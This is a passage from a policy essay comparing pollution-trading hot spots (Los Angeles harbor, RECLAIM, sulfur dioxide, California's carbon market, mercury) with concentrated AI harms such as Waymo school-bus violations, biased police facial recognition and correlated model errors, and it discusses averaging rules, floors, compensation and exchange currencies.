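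Weisbach uses "hot spot" narrowly, for any case in which the total harm depends on which source emits. By that definition carbon dioxide causes no hot spots, even though hot, poor countries suffer more from climate change than cool, rich ones. Most critics of trading use the term for a place where pollution has built up. The first kind of hot spot can occur without the second, because a small rise in exposure for 50 million people can do a great deal of harm without making any one place look unusually dirty.

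Environmental injustice is an unfair burden of pollution on a disadvantaged group. It differs from a hot spot and can exist without any trading. A city council that approves one waste incinerator after another in a neighborhood with little political influence treats the residents unjustly, even if every incinerator meets the same standard. Trades might also concentrate pollution in a wealthy suburb, which would be a hot spot but hardly an injustice. Weisbach notes that hot spots and injustice often coincide because disadvantage can make each unit of pollution more harmful and leave people less able to object to it.

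### Old cars for tanker vapors

The clearest case of local concentration comes from Los Angeles harbor. When a tanker takes on gasoline or crude oil, the liquid pushes out vapor containing benzene, which causes cancer. In 1991 the region's air pollution agency, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, adopted a rule that would have made oil companies capture about 95% of these vapors. In 1993, its Rule 1610 gave them a cheaper way to comply. They could buy old cars from the public, scrap them, and claim credit for the pollution the cars would have caused over about three more years on the road.

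Five oil companies did this instead of installing vapor equipment, according to Razon's *What is Good for the Market, Can be Bad for the Health* (1999), which draws heavily on the opponents' legal filings. The equipment would have cost each company about $5 million. The Los Angeles Times' *500 Old Cars to Be Scrapped in Smog Trade-Off Plan* reported that Unocal was the first to win approval, for a plan to scrap up to 500 cars and light trucks built before 1972.

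The exchange appeared to reduce smog across the region. For every 100 tons of vapor a terminal went on releasing, the scrapped cars had to account for 120 tons, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *UNOCAL RECEIVES CERTIFICATION IN CLEAN AIR PROGRAM*. But those cars had driven all over greater Los Angeles, while the vapor was released beside San Pedro and Wilmington, where most residents were Latino. A critic of the plan, writing in Los Angeles Times' *Car Smog Trade-Off Plan Ignores L.A. Harbor Threat*, already called the harbor area a "hot spot" and counted at least six major refineries around it.

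In 1997 the group Communities for a Better Environment complained to the EPA that the program violated federal civil rights law. Its legal director, Richard Drury, later argued the case in an academic journal. *Pollution Trading and Environmental Injustice* (Drury, Belliveau and colleagues, 1999) calls the city's air policy a "failed experiment" in its subtitle. LA Weekly reported that Chevron settled a lawsuit by agreeing to install pollution controls at its El Segundo refinery and to pay $500,000 for a mobile asthma clinic in Wilmington.

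Even the regional gain was doubtful. EPA officials wrote in 1999 that the rule did not reliably remove old cars' emissions from the air. If an owner would have junked a car that year anyway, scrapping it early prevented almost no pollution, and the terminal's neighbors breathed the vapor with almost no benefit to anyone else. A terminal releases far more benzene without vapor recovery than with it, but how many people the benzene made ill is harder to determine.

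### Smog permits in Los Angeles

Rule 1610 had only a slight link to RECLAIM, the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, though critics often discuss the two together. RECLAIM opened in 1994 with 392 plants, which traded permits to emit nitrogen oxides, an ingredient of smog. Credits from vehicles made up less than 0.02% of these permits. The market also covered sulfur dioxide and replaced more than 40 conventional rules, and the agency cut the number of permits by over 70% in ten years. To guard against hot spots, RECLAIM let plants near the coast, where the pollution was generally worse, buy permits only from other coastal plants, while inland plants could buy from either zone.

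At first, the agency issued more permits than the plants needed, and the surplus lasted until 1999. Then, during California's electricity crisis, power plants ran harder and the price of a permit rose from about $2,000 a ton in January 2000 to more than $120,000 in March 2001. The agency took 14 power producers out of the market that year. Moore (2011), in *RECLAIM*, quotes a projection that businesses had cut annual pollution by only 4,144 tons near the end of a decade in which they were supposed to cut it by about 13,000.

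That is a poor result, but the conventional rules might have missed the target too. To estimate what those rules would have achieved, Fowlie, Holland and Mansur (2011), in *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom*, matched each RECLAIM plant with three California plants still under them. The matched plants were in the same industry, had emitted similar amounts before 1994, and were in areas that also violated the federal ozone standard. By 2004 and 2005, the average RECLAIM plant had cut its emissions by about 21 tons a year more than its matches had, a difference equal to about 20% of its emissions before the program.

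Fowlie and colleagues then drew circles of up to two miles around each plant and looked at who lived inside them. The extra reductions did not vary significantly with the neighbors' income or race. A few neighborhoods probably ended up with more pollution than they would have had under conventional rules, but those were slightly richer and whiter than average.

But pollution doesn't stay inside a circle, and a circle can include both a hilltop and the valley below it. In Los Angeles, the hilltops tend to be richer, while pollution may settle in the valleys. In 2018, the economists Corbett Grainger and Thanicha Ruangmas repeated the comparison using a model of how wind carries pollution, run twice a day through a year of weather records. They also left out power companies, because 14 had spent several years outside the market.

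They found that poorer areas gained less. Among plants affecting people of similar race and ethnicity, reductions were about 15 tons smaller for each additional percentage point of poverty. At the same poverty rate, reductions were larger at plants whose pollution reached more Black residents and smaller at those whose pollution reached more Hispanic residents.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the wind study, too, most neighborhoods did better under trading than they would have under conventional rules, so its main finding is that the gains were unequal. Some neighborhoods appeared to get more pollution, and the worst affected were mostly in the southern part of Los Angeles County. Mansur and Sheriff also conclude, in *On the measurement of environmental inequality*, that RECLAIM benefited every demographic group. Fowlie and colleagues find no significant link with income,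 but this doesn't prove that there was none, especially if their circles were a poor guide to who was breathing the pollution.

Both comparisons stop in 2005. In 2017 the agency decided to wind RECLAIM down and return to conventional rules. Earthjustice's *How Environmental Justice Advocates Dismantled the Oil Industry’s Prized Pollution “Reduction” Program*, an account by lawyers who had sued over the program, says permits had become so cheap that refineries bought them instead of installing readily available controls. The lawyers say about half the refinery equipment in the market lacked such controls. Economists would blame the oversupply of permits, which a tighter cap would have fixed. But a rule requiring the controls would have made those refineries install them whatever permits cost.

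### Sulfur dioxide

The national market for sulfur dioxide had no zones, so a power plant could buy permits from any other plant in the country. Some analysts feared that plants in the Midwest would buy so many that acid rain would fall more heavily on parts of the East. Weisbach reports that later reviews found this didn't happen. The plants that caused the most concern were old, which made them the cheapest to replace with cleaner technology, so they match the example with Low as the plant in the city.

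Trading may nevertheless have made the program worse for people's health. In 2018 the economist Ron Chan and three colleagues estimated the damage from the 10.2 million tons of sulfur dioxide that plants in the program emitted in 2002. They compared it with the damage if no plant had traded and each had emitted only what its own permits for that year allowed, plus any saved permits it used. The actual damage was about $2.4 billion higher. Plants west of the Mississippi had sold permits to plants in the East, where more people live downwind.

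Both findings can be true because they concern different harms. The early worry was acid rain in particular places. Chan and colleagues counted harm to health, most of which comes from fine particles that form from sulfur dioxide and drift for hundreds of miles. They also used a different baseline. Emissions had fallen by about a third since 1990, so the air in the East could be much cleaner than before the program and still dirtier than it would have been without trading.

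The shift is also hard to see because the harm to each person could be small. If trading moved a million tons of pollution from places where a ton does $2,000 of damage to places where it does $4,400, that would account for the whole $2.4 billion. Spread evenly over 100 million people, the added damage would be $24 each, and looking for the dirtiest town would not reveal it. It would still be a hot spot in Weisbach's narrow sense, because moving the pollution increased the total harm.

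Chan and colleagues estimated that trading saved about $210 million a year in 1995 dollars. The extra health damage was roughly ten times as large, but we can't subtract one figure from the other. They calculated the savings against a rule holding every plant to the same emission rate, and the health damage against the permits each plant received under the 1990 law. Those permits reflected political bargaining as well as past fuel use, so a uniform rate might have put more or less of the pollution in the East than the permits did.

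### California's carbon market

Carbon dioxide can't create a hot spot, but the plants that emit it usually emit soot and nitrogen oxides as well. A refinery that buys carbon permits instead of burning less fuel keeps releasing all three. Environmental justice groups made this objection before California's carbon market began in 2013, and pointed to RECLAIM as a warning.

The first evidence seemed to support them. *Carbon trading, co-pollutants, and environmental equity*, a 2018 study by Cushing, Blaustein-Rejto and colleagues, compared the market's first three years with the two years before it. It found that 52% of the regulated plants had increased their greenhouse gas emissions within the state. Neighborhoods near these plants had larger shares of poor residents and people of color than neighborhoods near plants whose emissions had fallen. Local emissions could rise while total emissions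 stayed below the cap, partly because companies could also comply by using offset credits, most of them from projects outside California. The market had not yet made the distribution of local pollution fairer, but the study notes that this could change as the cap came down.

Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2020), in *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice*, tried to isolate the market's own effect. California requires only plants above a certain level of emissions to take part, so they compared changes at regulated and unregulated plants, then worked out where the pollution went. In their revised estimates, the market cut emissions of greenhouse gases, particulates and nitrogen oxides by 3% to 9% a year between 2012 and 2017 at the industrial plants in their sample.

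They also found that the gap in exposure between disadvantaged communities and others had narrowed. NBER's *California's Carbon Market Cuts Inequality in Air Pollution Exposure* reports that, in the first version of the study, the gap narrowed by 21% for nitrogen dioxide, 24% for sulfur dioxide and 30% for particulates.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Suppose a refinery emitted 100 tons of soot a year before the market opened and 104 afterwards, while similar refineries outside the market went from 100 to 112 because the economy was recovering from a recession. Compared with its own past, the refinery's pollution rose by 4%. Compared with the other refineries, the market cut its pollution by about 7% from what it would otherwise have been. A legislator deciding whether to keep the market needs the second number, though a family living next door has good reason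 to care about the first, since it describes the air they breathe.

The second number is harder to establish because it depends on the assumption that regulated and unregulated plants would have followed the same trend without the market. That is uncertain, since the regulated plants are larger. The studies also cover different plants and years. Even if the gap narrowed on average, pollution could still have risen around a particular refinery.

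Hernandez-Cortes and Meng point out that, in theory, the gap could either narrow or widen. If the plants near disadvantaged communities are cheap to clean up, they will make more of the cuts, and the gap will narrow. If they are expensive to clean up, their owners will buy permits instead, and the gap will widen.

### Mercury

Coal-fired power plants also emit mercury, some of which falls close to the plant and builds up in fish. Mercury damages the nervous system, especially in fetuses and young children. Weisbach adds that the danger rises rapidly with exposure, so concentrating the mercury in one place increases the harm even when the places are otherwise identical. If harm were the square of exposure, two lakes that each received 50 units would suffer 2,500 units of harm each, or 5,000 in total. If trading sent 75 units to one lake and 25 to the other, the total harm would rise to 6,250,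 a quarter more from the same amount of mercury.

The EPA nevertheless issued a rule in 2005 that capped the industry's mercury emissions and let power plants trade allowances. New Jersey, other states and several medical groups sued. In *New Jersey v. EPA* (2008), a federal appeals court struck the rule down on a different ground, without deciding whether trading would cause hot spots.

The case depended on whether the EPA had lawfully removed coal- and oil-fired power plants from the Clean Air Act's list of sources of hazardous pollutants. Sources on the list have to meet strict standards plant by plant. The EPA had added the power plants in 2000, but to allow trading, it took them off in 2005 and regulated them under another section of the Act. The Act lets the EPA remove a category only if it first finds that no source in it emits more than a level that protects public health "with an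 ample margin of safety", and that none will harm the environment. The EPA had made no such finding, so the power plants remained on the list, and the court also struck down the trading rule, which depended on their removal.

The required finding applies to every source, so a low industry average wouldn't have been enough. In 2012 the EPA replaced the trading rule with limits that each plant had to meet, although an owner could average emissions across similar boilers at the same site. The agency had expected mercury trading to produce large cuts at the biggest plants, as sulfur dioxide trading had. Nobody can test that prediction, because the court struck down the trading rule two years before the first mercury cap was due.

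### What uniform standards would have changed

The clearest hot spot was at Los Angeles Harbor, where companies left a toxic vapor uncontrolled at a few terminals in exchange for reductions scattered across the region. The program did not limit how much each terminal could release. The agency had already written a uniform standard that would have prevented this by capturing about 95% of the vapor at every terminal.

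RECLAIM's plants mostly traded with one another, within zones and under a cap that eventually fell substantially. If the matched comparison is right, keeping the conventional rules would have protected the few neighborhoods that did worse under trading but left most others with dirtier air. That may not hold for people living near refineries after 2005, when cheap permits let equipment operate without controls that a uniform standard would have required.

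Trading sulfur dioxide permits increased the damage because the permits moved toward places where more people would breathe the pollution. A ban on trading would have prevented that, but it wouldn't have put the pollution where it did the least damage. Weisbach observes that a conventional rule also creates a hot spot if it must treat every plant alike. When High is the plant in the city, giving each plant 50 units causes $7,000 of damage. A regulator who could limit High to 25 units and allow Low 75 would reduce the damage to $5,500, though the cuts would cost more.

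A uniform standard also doesn't limit how many polluters share a neighborhood. Even if all six refineries around Los Angeles Harbor met the same strict limit, the people living among them would still breathe the combined emissions.

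## Where AI harms concentrate and who bears them

Harm from AI can be concentrated in particular situations or among particular people, much as pollution is concentrated in particular places, and a good average can hide both. The public records on driverless cars and police facial recognition are detailed enough to check for such concentrations.

### Robotaxis and school buses

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where human drivers would have had about 58. People outside the cars also benefited, with 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

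Waymo takes the human figures from police records in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. Roughly a third of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for these. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The analysis is the company's own, but it uses public crash reports and the method of *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles. Even 271 million miles is too few to compare deaths precisely, because American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles.

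These figures count only crashes in which something touched a Waymo car. They omit the repeated cases in which a Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing but hit nobody. Schools in Austin recorded 19 of these violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*) because a software fault could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive past it. Waymo said it had already updated every affected car by November 17.

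On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the update (Coglianese, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The cars may also have driven more miles after the update, and schools may have watched them more closely, so the timing doesn't show that the update made the cars worse. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After*, 2026), and its recall filing reported no collisions (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

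An aggregate target would have required nothing of Waymo here. If the law had limited driverless cars to half the human rate of injury crashes, Waymo would have been allowed about 511 over 271.3 million miles. It had about 182. Even if each of the 25 violations in Austin and Atlanta had injured a child, the total would have been about 207.

A per-use floor would treat driving near children boarding a bus as a separate use. Waymo would have had to keep its cars off school-bus routes at boarding times until it showed that they stop reliably enough. But a regulator can't set or check such a floor without knowing how many stopped buses the cars encounter. Twenty-five violations would be a 1% failure rate over 2,500 encounters, but 0.01% over 250,000. Human drivers pass stopped buses too, so a fair comparison would also need their rate. American recall law already works somewhat like a floor,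 since a manufacturer has to fix a safety defect however few crashes its vehicles have overall.

### False matches in police searches

British police use facial recognition software to search about 19 million photographs of people they have taken into custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar photographs. Police can set a threshold, a minimum similarity score below which the software returns nothing.

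The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested this software for the government with pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 photographs. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports how often the software finds the right person when that person is in the database, and how often it returns somebody else when they aren't, which is a false match.

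| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, all searches | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

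The groups in the table describe the person in the picture that police submit. A false match harms the stranger whose custody photograph comes up rather than that person, though the two are usually of the same sex and ethnicity.

Suppose a rule allowed false matches in at most 3% of searches. If the limit applied to the average, police could use a threshold of 0.80, at which the false match rate for Black women is more than three times the limit. If the limit applied to each group, police would have to raise the threshold to 0.85. The software would then miss 26 of every 1,000 people in the database, up from 10.

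The average also depends on whom police search for. The laboratory tested fairly similar numbers of people from each group. If police instead searched for people in proportion to the arrest figures it cites, in which about seven in ten are white men, the average at a threshold of 0.80 would fall from 2.7% to about 0.6%, even though each group's rate stayed the same. In a similar calculation for a threshold of 0.70, the laboratory found that Black women, who account for about 1% of the arrests, would make up 9% of the people whom the software wrongly ranked first.

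Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the false matches but leaves a different inequality. The software then finds 98% of Asian people who are in the database, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. When it misses a guilty person, the one harmed is probably the victim of the crime.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The chiefs reversed the decision a month later, after police forces complained of getting fewer leads. The government wouldn't disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the share of correct matches at the operational setting above 99%, a level the laboratory's test reached only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower.

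A false facial recognition match should not by itself lead to a wrongful arrest, because two people are supposed to compare the faces and investigators are supposed to look for other evidence. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. A year later, police inspectors found that some investigators didn't know a match isn't evidence and that a few had relied on matches too heavily, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

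Harm also depends on how often a system is used on each group. In South Wales, police officers can scan a person's face with a phone. Ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people scanned in 2025, but about 7% of the population and 11% of those arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). At those rates, minority residents would face about four times as many false matches per person as white residents, even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

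### Repeated failure

A person may also meet several systems that make the same mistake. Suppose two employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, 1% of good applicants are wrongly rejected by both employers and 18% by just one. If the errors coincide, both employers reject the same 10%. Each system's error rate is the same in both cases, so neither an average nor a minimum standard for each system would reveal the difference. The difference matters to applicants because someone with one job offer is much better off than someone with none.

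Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined whether software sold by companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon for interpreting speech, text and faces tends to fail on the same inputs. In one test of spoken digits, three systems failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of recordings. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed together on about 2.7% of recordings, but they did so on 12.9%. Failures overlapped more than chance would predict in all eleven datasets.

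Some of these cases are simply hard. Systems failed together more often on faces whose expressions people also disagreed about, but they also failed together on some faces with clear expressions. The data track recordings, reviews and images, not individual people, so they don't show how often one person encounters the same failure in daily life.

Improvements to AI systems did little for the cases that every system got wrong. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's error rate on one set of customer reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points. Its system corrected 78 errors on reviews that both rival systems also misread, but made 78 new errors on other reviews that both rivals misread, so the number of reviews that all three misread stayed the same. Across all the improvements Toups and colleagues studied, only about 10% of the gains came in cases that every other system got wrong, although such cases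 made up 27% of the possible gains. Under an aggregate target, a developer would get just as much credit for the easier gains.

Toups and colleagues also compared two AI models and two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. The models failed together about 8 percentage points more often than independent errors would predict on the darkest skin, and slightly less often than predicted on the lightest. The dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models', but their overlap didn't vary significantly with skin tone. A second opinion from another model may therefore help dark-skinned patients least.

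Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

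They then simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. If every firm had used the same model for the same job, 75% would have received none, because all 20 firms would have interviewed the same people.

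Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job. Shared models also benefited some applicants in a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person and each person could take only one job. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the top-ranked applicants received several offers and could choose. Sending out more applications also gave people less of an advantage when firms shared a model, which helps those with little time to apply. But an applicant whom the shared model underrates is less likely to find another firm that rates her higher.

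*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but a person asking several chatbots for legal advice would have no way to tell which one to believe.

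No single firm can detect this kind of failure, because it doesn't know what the others decided. A regulator could give the same test cases to all the main systems in a field and publish the share of cases that every system gets wrong. Toups and colleagues recommend this sort of monitoring, along with some form of redress for the people affected. Such an approach would be closer to the radiation dose limits, which apply to a worker's total exposure across jobs, than to a limit on each employer.

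### Who benefits and who is at risk

A patient who uses AI triage takes the risk and gets the benefit. With police facial recognition, crime victims and the public benefit, while the risk falls on people whose photographs are in the database, including some whose photographs police should have deleted. An innocent person in that database gains only what everyone gains from better policing.

Waymo's safety benefits are shared more fairly than those of Koopman's imaginary robotaxis, which protected their passengers but tripled the danger to pedestrians. Waymo's record is better for pedestrians and cyclists too. Children who take the bus may also be safer overall, since they cross ordinary streets too. Their parents can still object to a danger that the company could have removed, and this kind of individual claim is the basis for a minimum standard.

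One response to an unequal distribution is to count harm to worse-off people more heavily. Economists already do this with money. Under the British Treasury's 2022 guidance on public spending, an extra pound for someone with half the average income can count for about two and a half times as much as one for someone with an average income. An AI rule could weight harms similarly, and a small weight may be enough to change a decision. In the earlier example, a developer could spare either 400 teenagers or 475 adults a month. If each harm to a teenager counted as 1.2 harms, the teenagers' total would be 480, and the developer would give them priority.

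The weights are open to dispute and, like trading ratios, they don't cap the harm to any one group. Weighting can also be a reason against a floor, because benefits to worse-off people deserve the same extra weight as harms. If a strict standard removes a service that poor patients depend on, that loss also gets extra weight.

Under a compensation scheme, a government accepts that some people will be harmed and makes those who benefit pay them. Since 1988 the American government has run a fund for people injured by certain vaccines, financed by a small tax on each dose. Claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A levy on AI sessions could pay for a similar fund.

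People can claim compensation only if they know they were harmed. A parent knows when a child has a serious reaction to a vaccine, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software misread her résumé. No payment to a family makes up for a death, and low payments may not give developers a financial reason to prevent injuries. In the example of the developer with three uses, preventing one harm in medical triage costs $10,000. If the law set compensation at $5,000, the developer would save money by paying injured patients and leaving the service as it was.

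The people at risk could also have a say in the rule. They had none when British police forces, which wanted more leads, persuaded their chiefs to lower the match threshold for facial recognition searches again. The people who might be falsely matched didn't know the decision was being made. Even the data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO said it was "disappointing" not to have been told. The government now plans an independent watchdog for police use of the technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

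A watchdog can demand information, but that doesn't give the people affected a say in decisions. Choosing who should speak for them is hard, particularly when they are children or don't know they are at risk. They may not want the strictest rule. Deaf people, for example, might prefer captions with some errors to no captions, and a regulator that never asked them could easily guess wrong.

### When a floor takes the service away

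If a floor is expensive to meet, a firm may withdraw the service or charge more for it. The people with the worst alternatives then lose the most, as with the rural triage service.

How much safety a floor gives up elsewhere depends on how narrowly it applies. If NHTSA had taken Waymo's whole fleet off the road until the company fixed the school-bus fault, passengers would have gone back to cars with human drivers. At the rates Waymo reports, that would mean about 3 more injury crashes for every million miles. Keeping the cars away from school buses at boarding times would have given up far less of that safety benefit.

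The higher police threshold is some of the best evidence of what can be lost by protecting each group. It cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 to 3,500. The documents don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, even the strictest threshold lost only about 8% of correct matches, but the test pictures were generally better than those from a security camera. Some of the lost leads would have identified real offenders, and losing them harmed those offenders' victims.

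That drawback came partly from old software. The government has bought a replacement that it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. A floor might have brought the replacement sooner by giving police a stronger reason to want it. At least one force, Essex Police, chose to pause its use of live facial recognition, which scans crowds in real time, after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

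A clearer case of withdrawal comes from outside AI. In 2016 the US Justice Department found that many of the free lectures the University of California, Berkeley, had put online broke disability law, partly because they lacked proper captions for deaf viewers. The university said fixing them would cost too much, and in 2017 it closed public access to more than 20,000 recordings. This took the lectures away from everyone else without helping deaf people. The standard didn't fail completely, though, since in 2022 the university agreed to make most of its online material accessible.

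Speakers of less common languages face the same risk because much of the cost of meeting a floor doesn't depend on the number of users. Suppose it costs $2 million to test and improve a medical chatbot in each language. That is 2 cents per person for a language with 100 million users, and $100 per person for one with 20,000. A firm would probably drop the smaller language. An aggregate target would let the firm keep the service but give it almost no reason to improve it, since 20,000 people barely affect the average. Whether these speakers are better off with a poor chatbot or none depends on whether they can reach a doctor who speaks their language.

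Higher prices can have a similar effect. In the example with three uses, meeting a floor of 3 harms per million sessions costs $19.7 million a month for medical triage alone. If triage patients paid for it, each session would cost them almost $2 more. Most people could afford that, but it might deter someone who uses the service because she can't afford a doctor. If the developer spread the cost across all of its billion sessions, each would cost about 2 cents more.

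A regulator can therefore choose who pays for a floor. American telephone companies have long contributed to a fund that subsidizes service in rural areas, where each line costs more, and they usually pass the charge on to their customers. If an AI rule worked the same way, the 100 million users of the larger language could each pay another 2 cents to cover the smaller one as well.

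## Whether unlike harms and benefits can be exchanged

In the example of the developer with three uses, every harm counted equally, whether it came from medical triage or a general question. A real averaging rule would need a common unit for such harms. A rule that allowed offsets would need a unit that covered benefits too, because the firm would be setting lives saved or illnesses cured against the harm it caused.

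Salzman and Ruhl (2001), in *Apples for Oranges*, call such a unit a "currency". They argue that trading protects the environment only if the currency measures what people care about, and that two things with the same value in the currency can still differ in type, place or time. Regulators count volatile organic compounds, a group of more than 600 chemicals, by the ton, although some are much more toxic than others. In the Los Angeles car-scrapping program, a ton of vapor beside the harbor counted the same as a ton that cars had spread across the region. Timing matters because these compounds form smog by reacting with nitrogen oxides, so an extra ton adds nothing to the smog when nitrogen oxides are scarce.

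A count of AI incidents could hide differences in how severe the harms are, who suffers them, and when. A leaked password and a fatal overdose might each count as one incident, and a developer might promise to prevent harm to other people next year to offset the harm it causes now.

### Acres of marsh

American wetland law shows what can go wrong when the unit of exchange is too simple. A developer who wants to fill in a marsh must first avoid damage where possible, then minimize it, and then compensate for what remains by restoring wetland elsewhere or buying credits for it. Official policy required the new wetland to match the old one in value and function. But Salzman and Ruhl found that most trades were based on acreage, sometimes at a ratio such as two new acres for each acre lost.

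Suppose a 10-acre wetland holds back floodwater above a town, and a developer replaces it with 20 acres of wetland in empty countryside. The official wetland total rises by 10 acres, but the town floods more often. If the old wetland was mature forest and the new one is a field of seedlings, wildlife may also lack equivalent habitat for decades.

Officials could choose from about 40 methods of assessing wetlands, and more than half of these measured at least some of the functions a wetland performs. But the detailed methods needed a lot of data. Salzman and Ruhl looked at 36 wetland banks established after 1994 and found that simple measures still dominated. The banks used the cheapest method that officials would accept, and officials rarely demanded a better one. Federal rules issued in 2008 favor measures of function where these are available and use acreage where they are not.

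Salzman and Ruhl also considered a universal currency, such as money or the risk of death. Regulators seldom use one for trading, partly because the estimates can take months to produce and come as ranges. An agency can decide on a rule knowing only that it would save 50 to 200 lives, but a firm that wants to trade those lives for something else needs a single number.

### Crashes, arrests and leaked conversations

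Exchanging one crash risk for another is the easiest case for AI. If an update to a driverless car causes 10 more injuries on highways and prevents 15 similar ones in cities, subtracting one from the other makes sense, although the victims are different people. If the injuries differ in severity, someone has to weight them. The US Department of Transportation counts a minor injury as 0.3% of a death. People can dispute that figure, but it at least compares physical injuries with one another.

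A wrongful arrest and a missed diagnosis have less in common. Health economists compare treatments using *quality-adjusted life years*, in which a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in half as good health counts as 0.5. A missed cancer that takes ten healthy years from a patient is a loss of 10. If a wrongful arrest leaves an innocent man so anxious that his health is 20% worse for a month, the loss is about 0.017, so by this measure one missed cancer is as bad as 600 wrongful arrests. The calculation includes the man's anxiety but leaves out his lost liberty, his humiliation in front of his children and the fact that the police had no right to hold him. The measure also gives less weight to saving older people, because they have fewer years left to lose.

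Money can measure more kinds of harm. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and American agencies use values somewhat above that. A regulator could likewise ask what people would pay to avoid a wrongful arrest. But rich people can pay more than poor people to avoid the same harm. Court awards have a similar bias, as the legal scholar Ariel Porat points out in *Misalignments in Tort Law* (2011). Courts expect drivers to take equal care in rich and poor neighborhoods, but they award more to an injured person who earned more. If an AI rule measured harm by such awards, a developer could reduce its measured harm by shifting errors from well-paid users to badly paid ones.

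Pricing harms in dollars also allows many small harms to add up to a large one. Suppose 10 million people would pay an average of $5 each to keep their conversations with a chatbot private. Preventing a leak would be worth $50 million, the same as preventing five deaths at $10 million each. A rule that counted only dollars would allow a developer that prevented the leak to cause five more deaths. On Scanlon's view that exchange is wrong, because no single person's loss of privacy compares with a death. The average also hides people who would lose far more than $5, such as a woman whose violent former husband could learn her new address from the leak.

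Governments still have to compare unlike harms when they set budgets, and money is a reasonable, if rough, way to do it. A regulator could use dollar values to decide whether to hire more privacy inspectors or more medical ones without having to let a firm with good privacy exceed the limit on deaths. If the values are wrong, the regulator can correct its budget the following year, but a firm with a legal right to trade one harm against another will look for exchanges where the errors favor it.

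### The record of carbon credits

Offsets must also be additional, meaning they would not have happened without the money from the credit. This is hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened without that money. A carbon credit stands for one ton of carbon dioxide kept out of the air or removed from it. Its seller therefore has to estimate a baseline, the emissions expected without the money, and claim the difference between that and the actual result.

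*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) checked these claims by combining 14 studies of 2,346 projects. It included only studies with a credible comparison, such as similar land or households outside the project. The projects had produced credits for almost a billion tons of emissions, about a fifth of all credits issued, but less than 16% of these credits represented real reductions.

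The share was 68% for plants that destroyed the industrial gas HFC-23, 25% for projects to prevent deforestation and 11% for efficient cookstoves. The studies found no statistically significant reductions from Chinese wind farms or American forest management. Probst and colleagues counted both as zero, which may be too low because a study can miss a small effect. The review found no suitable studies of credits from solar power, landfill gas and several other kinds of project.

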